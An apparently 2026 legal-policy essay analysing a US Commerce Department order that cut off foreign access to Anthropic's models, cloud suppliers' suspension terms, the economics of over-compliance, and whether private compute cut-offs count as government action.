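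Anthropic also announced that it would give officials early access to its most capable models and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing. It called some of this a continuation of earlier work, and it may have been willing to do the rest anyway. But it made these commitments while its main product was offline and the same department was deciding when it could return. The shutdown could also influence how other developers respond to the administration's framework for testing models before release. The framework is officially voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it.

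### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

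Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. A programmer in Canada, for example, needed permission under a provision about the intelligence services of countries like China and Russia. The House members instead asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, ECRA requires before the department can treat something as an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

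Both authorities also apply only if Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. The user types a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. For users abroad, Commerce has to show that this exchange sends controlled technology out of the country. For foreigners inside the United States, it has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

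BIS's past statements make both difficult. In 2016 it explained that a release has to reveal the technology, and that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Harvard Law Review compares a model to ordinary software, which programmers write as readable source code and a computer converts into object code it can run. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. Someone who only exchanges messages with a model sees even less of how it works. BIS's older advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion, and Mayer Brown counts the House's remote-access bill as further evidence that BIS lacked this power.

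Commerce could answer that the weights are technology, and Rozenshtein observes that they are the easiest part of a model to treat that way. But a control on weights would reach only those foreign employees of Anthropic who have access to them. Commerce might also point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' abilities in this way. But distillation is slow and imperfect, much like reconstructing source code, and the regulations do not treat that possibility as a release.

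A better argument concerns the models' answers, which plainly do reach the user. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and some of Fable's potential answers, such as instructions for tools used in cyberattacks, might meet that definition. Rozenshtein thinks the regulations arguably cover such outputs. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify banning all foreign use because of a few dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block them, which depends on facts that Anthropic disputed.

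The regulations' exemption for published software gives Anthropic a weak argument. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly use the exemption because its models were so widely available. But the main objection to the order assumes that users never receive the model, and if they don't, it is hard to see how Anthropic has published it.

The critics have the better reading of the rules as they stood in June, at least for an order this broad. BIS's November rule did not settle the matter, because it controls chips, not remote access to them. A letter ordering a cloud supplier to stop renting chips in Ohio to a foreign customer would raise the June question again, because the chips would stay in Ohio and only the customer's access to them would cross a border.

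### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government over the shutdown. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is American, but its developers include Canadians who work from Canada. It had built its product around Anthropic's models and described the harm from the shutdown as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that AI was moving so fast that it could not catch up after a suspension.

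Legion sued the federal government on June 23 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Anthropic was not a party. According to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order went beyond ECRA, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The APA governs how US agencies make rules and how courts review them. The emergency powers act gives the president power over foreign transactions in an emergency but exempts "informational materials", which Legion argued included Fable. Lutnick had not relied on that act, so the exemption argument would probably have mattered only if the government had later invoked it.

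Legion asked the court to vacate the order, which would have cancelled it for everyone, and to issue a preliminary injunction stopping the government from enforcing it in the meantime. Because Legion was a customer and not the recipient of the letter, it might first have had to show that it was entitled to sue.

The court never ruled on these questions because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government withdrew the order without having to defend it and can still issue a similar one.

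Legion at least knew whom to sue, because Anthropic had announced within hours that the government was behind the shutdown. A start-up that received only a two-line email about a compliance review would not know there was a government letter to challenge.

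## Supplier contracts and the incentive to cut off too many customers

The supplier that suspended the hypothetical start-up with a two-line email probably kept to its contract. A supplier needs a contractual right to stop the service, whether it acts on a regulation, a phone call or its own screening software, and the large cloud companies have given themselves broad rights to do so. They also lose far more by serving one prohibited customer than by turning away one lawful customer, so they have good reason to use those rights freely.

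### What the standard contracts allow

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could expose AWS or anyone else to liability (AWS 2026). A suspected export violation easily meets that test. AWS may therefore suspend the start-up even though it is American-owned, provided AWS had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. AWS may also terminate an account at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities".

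AWS protects its customers' data more carefully than their access to its services. It promises to give content to a government only when the law or a binding order requires it, and to tell the customer unless that would be illegal. But a government request is enough to let AWS terminate an account. The official who telephoned about the start-up in Ohio could not get its files with a phone call, but her call could give AWS a contractual ground for closing the start-up's account.

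Google Cloud (2025) gives customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable-use policy, but it may suspend them immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires this, or if they have used the service in breach of export-control law. Google promises to explain the basis for an immediate suspension if the customer asks, unless the law forbids it, and to lift the suspension once the problem is resolved. It may also terminate the contract if it reasonably believes the customer has violated export-control law. In September 2026 ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online contracts, recorded a further right for Google to terminate immediately if it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be cured.

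Azure's terms are the most lenient on paper. Under its Online Subscription Agreement of March 2019, Microsoft suspends only the minimum necessary part of a service, for as long as the reason lasts, and gives notice first unless it reasonably believes it must act immediately. The acceptable-use policy in Microsoft's *For Online Services* bans any use prohibited by law, regulation or "governmental order or decree". According to Microsoft's *Online transaction risk management guide*, the company acts on both confirmed and suspected violations. Many newer Azure customers have signed a different standard contract, the Microsoft Customer Agreement.

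| | AWS | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk, possible liability, possible fraud, material breach, non-payment | Breach of terms, unauthorised access to data, non-payment | Legal requirement, threat to the service, breach of policy or export law, late payment |
| Notice | At the time of suspension | Beforehand, unless urgent | 24 hours for policy breaches; none promised in urgent cases |
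| Time to fix the problem before termination | 30 days, if it can be fixed | 60 days after suspension | 30 days for a material breach; none for a suspected export violation |
| Cap on damages | Previous 12 months' fees | Previous 12 months' fees | Previous 12 months' fees |
| Internal appeal | None promised | None promised | None promised |

A supplier may run an appeals process anyway, but it can drop the process without breaching these clauses. AWS and Google can also end an ordinary cloud contract without a reason on 30 days' notice.

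All three companies exclude liability for lost revenue and lost profits, and AWS also excludes liability for its service being unavailable. A developer whose training run stops halfway could therefore recover very little, even if it proved a breach. When AWS terminates a customer's contract for cause or at a government's request, the customer also loses the 30 days that others get to retrieve their data. An AI developer's data might include a half-trained model.

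Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, and a signed agreement overrides Google's standard terms. A developer renting 1,000 chips might get longer notice or a named contact. But suppliers are unlikely to promise to keep serving a customer they believe the law forbids them to serve.

### Parler, Nayara and an Israeli military unit

On January 9, 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler, a social network popular with the American right, that it would suspend all services the following night because Parler was not removing posts that incited violence. Parler sued and asked a federal court to restore the service during the lawsuit, citing a contract clause that gave either side 30 days to fix a material breach. In its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington pointed to the next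 clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS had that right if Parler was in breach, and Parler did not deny that posts on its platform broke the rules.

AWS has since narrowed this wording. A breach must now be "material" to justify suspension, and if the customer can remedy the breach, AWS must wait 30 days after suspending before terminating. Parler would have a better argument against termination today, but it would still be offline because AWS can suspend immediately.

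The start-up, unlike Parler, would deny that it had broken any rule. It would have to show that AWS's belief about who owned it was unreasonable, without having seen the record that AWS relied on. A quick court order would also be hard to get. The judge accepted that Parler's injuries might be irreparable, but gave that claim much less weight because Parler admitted that damages could compensate for much of the harm. A court could therefore refuse a customer an order because damages are an adequate remedy, even though the customer's contract excludes most of those damages.

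Parler dropped the federal case in March 2021. In a later state lawsuit, it asked for damages instead of renewed hosting, MyNorthwest reported. A federal judge sent that lawsuit back to the county court, according to The Chronicle's *Parler's dispute with Amazon headed back to King County Superior Court*.

Nayara Energy's case is closer to an export-control cut-off. Nayara runs India's third-largest refinery, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then suspended its services. Employees lost access to email and to company data they needed for daily operations, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). S&P Global reported that Nayara complained Microsoft had acted solely on its "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

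Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration statute, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract (WorldECR, 2025). The court issued notice on July 28. Microsoft restored the services on the morning of July 30, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025), whose parent company had supplied Nayara with replacement email in the meantime. The court only recorded that the immediate grievance was resolved, left Nayara free to return to court, and told Microsoft to address any further concerns, although Nayara described the outcome as a ruling in its favour.

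No court decided whether the sanctions required the suspension. Microsoft said it was in discussions with the EU about "service continuity", so it was apparently still working out what the law required after it had suspended service. Suspending first suited Microsoft, which risked penalties by waiting, but it left Nayara without email while the question was open. Nayara could afford to go to court within days, but a small AI developer might not have the money, or know which law its supplier was relying on.

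Microsoft treated the Israeli military differently. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing a vast number of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. In September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of the defence ministry. According to Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*, he said the review had used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages, not the customer's content. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, told the ministry why and kept the rest of its business with the ministry in place.

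When Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, and no regulator was threatening to fine it for each day it waited, it investigated for several weeks and then made a limited cut. Nayara was on a sanctions list, and Microsoft suspended its service before investigating. Two cases cannot prove that the threat of penalties explains the difference, since public pressure and the value of each customer also differed. But a simple calculation of the supplier's costs predicts the same pattern.

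### When refusing pays

Suppose a supplier earns a profit M from a customer if the customer is lawful, and suffers a loss F if the customer turns out to be prohibited. The supplier thinks the probability of a violation is p. If it keeps the customer, its expected gain is:

(1 − p) × M − p × F

If it refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Refusal is therefore the better choice when the expected gain is negative, which happens when:

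p > M / (M + F)

If a supplier would earn $2 million from serving a permitted customer and lose $300 million from serving a prohibited one, it should refuse any customer that it thinks has more than about a 0.7% chance (2/302) of being prohibited.

If a supplier has 1,000 such customers, each with a 1% chance of being prohibited, about 990 are lawful and ten are not. Refusing them all loses the supplier $1.98 billion in profit from the lawful customers but saves it the $3 billion that the prohibited ones would have cost. Its shareholders are better off, even though it has cut off 99 lawful customers for every prohibited one.

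The formula leaves out what refused customers lose and the harm a prohibited customer might do to the public. If each wrongful refusal costs the start-up $20 million on top of the supplier's lost $2 million, a threshold of one in 151 is right for society only if serving a prohibited customer does about $3.3 billion of harm. Officials who fear that a foreign military will train dangerous models might accept that figure. It seems high for one customer with 1,000 H100s, but nobody has a reliable estimate.

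### What a violation costs

For each violation, ECRA lets BIS impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (about $374,000 by 2025 after inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. Wilful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

The example uses the $300 million that the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in April 2023 for selling Huawei more than seven million drives without a licence. In July 2025 the chip-design software maker Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million to BIS and the Justice Department over sales to a Chinese military university. The chipmaking equipment manufacturer Applied Materials settled with BIS for about $252 million in February 2026 over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

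These companies sold goods, often in many shipments over months or years, so $300 million is near the top of the range for one cloud customer. If 1,000 H100s cost $30,000 each, a penalty of twice their value would be $60 million, and the threshold would rise to 3.2%. BIS might also never find out about a violation. If it penalised only one in ten, the expected loss would fall from $300 million to $30 million, and the threshold would be 6.3%. But a cloud company that could no longer buy advanced chips might lose billions, and the November rule includes a warning of "future export restrictions", which could cause such a loss.

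### Safe harbours and compensation

A safe harbour would reduce F by protecting a supplier from penalties if it carried out specified checks in good faith. Compensation for wrongful cut-offs would instead make it more expensive to refuse lawful customers. If the supplier must pay C to each lawful customer it refuses, the threshold becomes (M + C) / (M + C + F).

The start-up's annual fees are a plausible value for C. It pays $2.30 an hour for each chip, or about $20 million a year in total. The standard contracts cap damages at roughly the same amount.

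| Arrangement | Profit plus compensation | Loss from a violation | Refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2 million | $300 million | 0.7% |
| Compensation of $20 million | $22 million | $300 million | 6.8% |
| Safe harbour that leaves $10 million in legal and other costs | $2 million | $10 million | 16.7% |
| Both | $22 million | $10 million | 68.8% |

If a supplier had a safe harbour and also had to compensate customers it wrongly cut off, it would gain by keeping a customer it thought was probably prohibited. The safe harbour therefore has to exclude suppliers that have "knowledge" of a violation and require checks good enough to find one. A supplier that feared paying compensation might also refuse doubtful customers at the start, before they had a contract to sue on.

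The supplier can also investigate who controls the start-up. If $100,000 spent on lawyers and ownership research would settle the question, it is worth spending for a $2 million profit, but not for a customer worth $5,000. The simple form of the rule therefore predicts the most over-enforcement where customers are small or the supplier has no time to check.

### Mistakes in copyright, banking and sanctions

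Nobody has measured how often suppliers wrongly cut off compute customers. Researchers have studied other private enforcers, including websites that remove material after a copyright complaint. US law protects a website from liability if it removes the material promptly.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4.2% named material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and another 28.4% raised other questions about their validity. These are errors by the complainants, and Google did not necessarily act on all of them. In 2004, Sjoera Nas of the Dutch group Bits of Freedom tested how hosts respond to such errors. She put an out-of-copyright text from 1871 on sites with ten internet providers and then sent false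 complaints, and seven of the providers removed it.

The experiment's sample of ten providers is small. A host also earns almost nothing from one web page, so it has much less reason to read a complaint carefully than a supplier whose customer is worth millions. The experiment still shows how a host may behave when checking a complaint costs more than the customer is worth.

Banks resemble compute suppliers more closely, because they face heavy penalties for missing a criminal. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report. It estimated that 80% of them (plus or minus 11 percentage points) had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because those customers drew closer regulatory oversight. The survey could not show how many of those customers were innocent.

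Eckert, Guinane and Hall (2017), in *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, surveyed 305 American charities that work abroad. Two-thirds reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, at 37%, while only about 6% had lost an account. The results are self-reported, and some charities may have misjudged the cause, but they suggest that a cautious private enforcer often delays and questions customers before it drops them. For a developer in the middle of a training run, a delay of several weeks could do much of the same harm as a refusal.

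Sanctions offer evidence on a larger scale. In *Friendly Fire* (2020), Crozet and Hinz used a statistical model of world trade to estimate what Western countries would have exported to Russia without the sanctions and counter-sanctions of 2014. They attributed about 90% of the lost exports to products that Russia had not banned. French customs records suggested that banks' reluctance to finance trade was an important reason. Western sanctions themselves restricted some goods and some lending, so not all of this loss was over-compliance. The figure suggests that lawful trade suffers when intermediaries withdraw, but it is weak evidence of how a cloud company would treat one valuable customer.

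### Competition and lost revenue

Suppliers can reasonably reply that they make money by renting out chips, and that a company that drops customers on weak suspicion will lose them to its rivals and may frighten those who remain. If a wrongful cut-off costs the supplier $10 million in future business instead of $2 million, the threshold for cutting off a customer rises from 0.7% to 3.2%.

Companies hold on to revenue when the law allows it. Evenett and Pisani (2022) counted 1,404 EU and G7 companies that had subsidiaries in Russia when it invaded Ukraine. By late November 2022, only 8.5% had divested at least one subsidiary, despite strong public pressure. Most had no legal duty to leave, so they stood to lose much more by leaving than by staying, and the decision rule predicts that they would stay.

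Customers can sometimes move to another provider, too. Unit 8200 appears to have taken its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the Guardian's report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Parler had more trouble, because at least six large providers reportedly turned it away before it came back online in mid-February 2021 with a smaller company, SkySilk, according to Competition Policy International's *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*. A small host can run a social network, but few could supply a customer that needs 1,000 H100s.

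Competition helps least when every supplier faces the same penalty. A rival considering taking on the start-up will probably check similar ownership databases, find the same mistaken record and make the same calculation. It may also ask why the last supplier suspended the account.

Seagate's case shows the risk to a supplier that keeps selling to a customer its competitors have dropped. When the United States tightened its rules on Huawei in 2020, the two other large makers of hard drives stopped selling to the company. Seagate interpreted the rules differently and took over the business. BIS later cited the competitors' withdrawal when it explained Seagate's $300 million penalty.

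## When a private cut-off counts as government action

When every supplier has turned away a start-up because of the same mistaken record, its contract and competition among suppliers offer little help. Constitutional due process, if it applied, could entitle the start-up to notice and a hearing. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments require due process from the federal government and the states respectively, but not from a private company acting for itself. The start-up therefore has to show state action before a court will consider whether its treatment was fair.

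In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co., Inc.* (1982), Justice Byron White wrote that this limit protects individual freedom by restricting the reach of federal law and federal judges, and that it saves governments from answering for things they did not do. He then set two requirements. The harm must come from a right that the government created, or from a rule of conduct imposed by the government or by someone it is responsible for. The party that caused the harm must also be one who may "fairly be said to be a state actor". Courts have several tests for the second requirement. Most come from cases about the states, but courts apply them to the federal government too.

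### Functions that belong to government

A private company is a state actor when it exercises a power that has traditionally belonged to government alone, such as running an election. Supplying electricity is not such a power. Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* that a private utility cut off Catherine Jackson's power in York, Pennsylvania, in October 1971, claiming that she had not paid her bills and had tampered with the meter. She argued that due process entitled her to notice, a hearing and a chance to pay.

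Jackson had a better case than most cloud customers would. The utility was the only one in town, the state regulated it closely, and a state commission had approved the document reserving the company's right to disconnect people who did not pay. She lost six to three in 1974. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that neither regulation nor a monopoly turns a company's decisions into the state's. Pennsylvania required utilities to provide service but had no duty to provide it itself. The commission's approval did not matter either, because the commission had not "put its own weight on the side of the proposed practice by ordering it".

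The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private non-profit to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The non-profit suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it, and they sued under the First Amendment. The Court held, by five votes to four, that "very few" functions belong exclusively to government and that running these channels is not one of them. It likened the city's choice of the non-profit to a government licence or contract, which does not make a company a state actor.

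Renting out chips is even further from a traditional government function. Courts start from the conduct that the plaintiff complains about, which here is a company's refusal to do business. The start-up could argue that the relevant function is deciding who may receive strategic technology, which sounds much more like government work, but exporters have long had to judge for themselves whether a sale needs a licence.

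### Orders, encouragement and joint action

A government is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the government's. That test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982). Private nursing homes in New York were discharging patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for the poor, or moving them to cheaper care. The patients sued state officials because the homes did not give them adequate notice or hearings.

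The patients pointed out that regulations required the homes to make every possible effort to move patients to the right level of care, and that homes could be fined or excluded from Medicaid if they did not comply. The Court replied that these penalties did not dictate what happened to any particular patient. Doctors and administrators made those decisions, using professional standards that the state had not set. Rehnquist wrote that the Court would have faced "a different question" if New York had commanded the transfers.

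A supplier's compliance officer also makes a judgement about one customer under threat of penalties. But she applies BIS's definition of knowledge, its test for the parent company and its threshold for TPP. If she finds that all three are met, the supplier needs a licence to provide the compute. Her use of BIS's standards is the start-up's best argument for treating its case differently from *Blum*.

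A company can also become a state actor by acting jointly with officials. In *Lugar*, a Virginia oil dealer sued a truck-stop operator over a debt and told a court clerk that the operator might dispose of his property to avoid paying. The clerk issued an order freezing the property, and the sheriff carried it out. A judge lifted the order 34 days later because the dealer had not established the grounds for it. The operator then sued the dealer, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the dealer was a state actor, because officials had seized the property at its request.

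The debtor won only part of his case, however. He could challenge the Virginia statute for allowing seizure without a proper procedure, but he could not bring a constitutional claim over the dealer's misuse of it. White wrote that misuse "could in no way be attributed to a state rule or a state decision".

The start-up's most natural complaint is that the supplier misidentified its parent, which under *Lugar* looks like a private mistake rather than government action. It has a better constitutional argument against the scheme itself, under which BIS has suppliers identify Chinese-owned customers and gives those customers no way to contest the finding. Even then, it may have trouble suing the supplier, because White confined his holding to seizures of property before judgment, and no official seized the start-up's chips.

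### Shared control and invited action

In *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a private association regulating school sports was a state actor, although nobody had coerced it. The association had fined Brentwood Academy, a private school, $3,000 and barred its football and boys' basketball teams from playoffs for two years because the school had written to incoming students about spring practice. Public schools made up 84% of the association's members. Public school administrators held every voting seat on its governing boards, and members of the state education board also sat on those boards. The Court held that this "pervasive entwinement" made the association's rule enforcement state action.

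Officials do not run any cloud company in this way, but the test could matter if suppliers set up a shared blocklist and government staff helped choose the names on it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Ass'n* (1989) is more useful to a cut-off customer, because it covered tests that the government permitted but did not require. Federal rules required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after major accidents, but let them choose whether to test after certain lesser incidents. The Court held that even the optional tests counted as government searches, because the government had removed legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the tests done. The rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented testing, let the government obtain results, and forbade railroads to bargain away their power to test. Workers who refused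 a test had to be taken off duty. The workers still lost, because the Court found the tests reasonable.

The U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Railway Employes' Department v. Hanson* (1956). Federal law allowed railroads and unions to agree that every worker must join the union, and it overrode laws in 17 states that banned such agreements. The Court accepted that these private agreements raised constitutional questions because federal law gave them their force.

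Suppliers' contracts already let them suspend customers, so federal law does not need to override those contracts. This makes *Skinner* harder to use against suppliers. It would be easier to use if Congress protected suppliers from customers' lawsuits, forbade them to promise uninterrupted service and required them to report every cut-off to BIS. Some of these measures may be good policy, but a government that adopted all of them would have trouble arguing that cut-offs were private decisions.

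### *American Manufacturers v. Sullivan*

*American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Company v. Sullivan* (1999), a U.S. Supreme Court case, is the closest analogy for a supplier that may suspend a customer but does not have to. Pennsylvania required insurers to pay for injured workers' reasonable and necessary medical treatment within 30 days of the bill. A 1993 reform let an insurer that doubted a treatment file a one-page form with a state office and stop paying while an outside reviewer assessed the treatment. The office checked only that the form was complete. Ten workers and two organisations sued because insurers had cut off payments without first notifying or hearing from the workers.

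The appeals court sided with the workers. It reasoned that insurers had become an arm of the state within a "complex and interwoven regulatory web", and it stressed that no insurer could stop paying without the state office's authorisation. A start-up cut off under an export rule might make a similar argument.

The Supreme Court reversed. Pennsylvania authorised insurers to withhold payment but did not require it, and insurers decided for themselves whether to do so. Rehnquist wrote that giving insurers the option may have encouraged them a little, but no more than creating any legal remedy encourages people to use it. He dismissed the state office's role as "paper shuffling". He also rejected the idea that stopping payments was a government function, because insurers had been free to withhold disputed payments before the state had any compensation law, and the reform gave back part of that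 freedom.

Cloud companies could likewise refuse customers long before BIS turned its attention to cloud services. If a supplier is unsure about the Shenzhen fund and suspends the account to be safe, it is doing something it was already free to do, though for a new reason. A court following *Sullivan* would almost certainly treat the suspension as private action.

BIS can therefore affect how far the Constitution applies to a cut-off by writing its rules more or less clearly. A cut-off looks like the government's act if BIS names the customer and orders the supplier to stop. Under a vague rule with heavy penalties, suppliers will drop the same customer and many others, but each cut-off will look like a business judgement. Vague rules thus help protect BIS from constitutional challenges, though nothing suggests that it leaves them vague for this purpose.

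The comparison has two limits. First, the Pennsylvania insurer faced no penalty for paying a doubtful bill, whereas a supplier that keeps a doubtful customer might lose hundreds of millions of dollars. A potential loss that large makes it less convincing to describe the cut-off as "authorised but not required". Second, Rehnquist accepted that the outside reviewer's decision, unlike the insurer's, may properly count as state action. If the government set up a body to hear appeals from cut-off customers, that body would probably have to meet constitutional standards even though the suppliers did not.

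### Claims against technology companies

People removed from social networks have brought many of the recent cases, and they have mostly lost. The leading decisions come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all based there, so the court's view of state action matters a good deal to compute customers.

In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), a California election office flagged a user's post about election fraud to Twitter, which labelled it and later suspended him over further posts. The court held that Twitter had used its own judgement under its own rules, and that the state had only asked it to review the post. In the Ninth Circuit's *Rogalinski v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2023), the plaintiff cited White House statements and posts that officials had flagged, but he did not allege facts suggesting that Meta had acted on any of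 the flags. The judges held that "consultation and information sharing" that does not lead to the removal at issue is not joint action.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). Meta had restricted a vaccine-sceptical group's posts, fundraising and advertising on Facebook after communications with federal officials. The group lost 2–1. According to Above the Law's *Court To RFK Jr*, the majority found that the group had failed the first part of the *Lugar* test and that this alone was enough to defeat its claim, though it acknowledged that the circuit's cases had been inconsistent on the point. The court also rejected the group's argument, based on *Skinner*, that Congress had encouraged removals by giving websites immunity for them. Calvert's *The Supreme Court's Recent Rulings Buttress Platforms' Wins over Robert F. Kennedy* (2024) noted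 that in the same month the court refused to order YouTube to restore videos from Kennedy's presidential campaign.

Children's Health Defense's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Meta's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) answered that independent fact-checkers were responsible for most of the restrictions and that the group had alleged only general government efforts against misinformation. The ruling was still good law in July 2026, when the Ninth Circuit (2026) relied on it to dismiss First Amendment claims by a plaintiff named Fletcher over Meta's conduct. The claims failed because Fletcher had not shown that Meta fell within an exception such as coercion or joint action.

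If failing the first part of the test always defeats a claim, a supplier can protect itself simply by citing its own terms in the suspension email, whatever an official told it by phone. But Meta had no legal duty to remove posts and faced no statutory fine for leaving them up. These cases are therefore a better guide for a supplier that gets a call from an official than for one trying to obey an export rule.

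### The start-up's three suspensions

When the supplier suspends the start-up because of the November rule, the first part of the *Lugar* test is arguable. BIS imposed a rule of conduct, and the supplier believed it was following that rule. But the supplier was wrong about the start-up's parent, so a court could call this private misuse of a public rule. On the second part, the supplier will cite *Blum* and argue that penalties did not dictate its decision about this customer. The start-up will reply that BIS wrote the standards, but the supplier would probably win.

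The answer changes if BIS sends an "is informed" letter that names the start-up. The government has then chosen the target, so it has given the command that was missing in *Blum*. The June letter to Anthropic was such a command for foreign users, and arguably for Americans too, because Anthropic could not separate the two groups in time.

**The informal request.** The official who phones about chips in Ohio cites no rule, so the start-up has to show that she coerced the supplier or acted jointly with it. The start-up is in a stronger position than O'Handley was, because the supplier took the official's word instead of investigating. The start-up would still have to prove that the call took place and that it caused the suspension. In 2024 the Supreme Court refined the law on threats by officials in *NRA v. Vullo* and on proof of causation in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

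If the supplier cut off the start-up under its own terms and nobody in government took an interest in the start-up, there is no state action under any of the tests. The law made the supplier's lawyers cautious when they drafted those terms, but that is not significant encouragement.

### Suing the supplier and suing the agency

State action determines only whether a court will attribute a private company's conduct to the government, though courts and lawyers often discuss it as if it settled whether anyone has to answer for a cut-off under the Constitution. BIS is part of the government, so a customer that challenges the November rule itself, or a letter, does not have to prove state action. The customer does have to prove it to hold BIS responsible for what one supplier found about the customer's parent company, the kind of claim that failed in *Blum*.

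Conversely, the government can be responsible when the company is not liable. In *Sutton v. Providence St. Joseph Medical Center* (1999), a hospital refused to hire a man who, for religious reasons, would not give it the social security number that federal law required it to collect. The Ninth Circuit held that obeying a law of general application does not by itself make a private employer liable as a government actor. By that reasoning, even a supplier that correctly followed the November rule could tell the start-up to take its complaint to BIS.

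Suing BIS also has problems. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that about 180 residents had no right to a hearing before the government withdrew their nursing home's approval, because the harm to them was an "indirect and incidental" result of action against the home. BIS could argue that it regulates suppliers and affects customers only indirectly. The start-up has a good reply, since the government acted against the nursing home because of the home's own failings, whereas the November rule restricts suppliers because of who their customers are.

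Both the supplier and the agency can be proper defendants. The sports association in *Brentwood* argued that nobody needed to sue it, because people could already sue the public schools that applied its rules. The Court treated this as a request for special treatment and rejected it.

The start-up's remedies depend heavily on whether a state or the federal government was behind the cut-off. The debtor in *Lugar* sued under section 1983, a federal statute that allows damages against anyone who violates constitutional rights under the authority of state law. If a state ordered a cut-off and the supplier acted jointly with state officials, the start-up could sue the supplier under the same statute. The supplier might escape damages by showing good faith, a defence that *Lugar* left open. Section 1983 does not apply to people acting under federal law, which includes export controls.

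| What the start-up wants | From the supplier | From the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for a breach of the Constitution | Not available | Almost never from an official, and not from an agency |
| A court order, such as one requiring a hearing | Possible if the supplier is a state actor | Possible against a rule, a letter or an official's threats |
| Damages under ordinary law | For breach of contract, up to the contract's cap | For some wrongs by officials, but not for interfering with a contract |

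In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal agents for damages over an unconstitutional search, although no statute authorized the suit. It has since refused nearly every request to extend that decision. *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) ruled out such claims against a private company that ran a halfway house for federal prisoners, and *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) made new kinds of claims against officials almost impossible. Even if the start-up proved that its supplier was acting for BIS, it could not use a *Bivens* claim to recover the cost of its interrupted training run.

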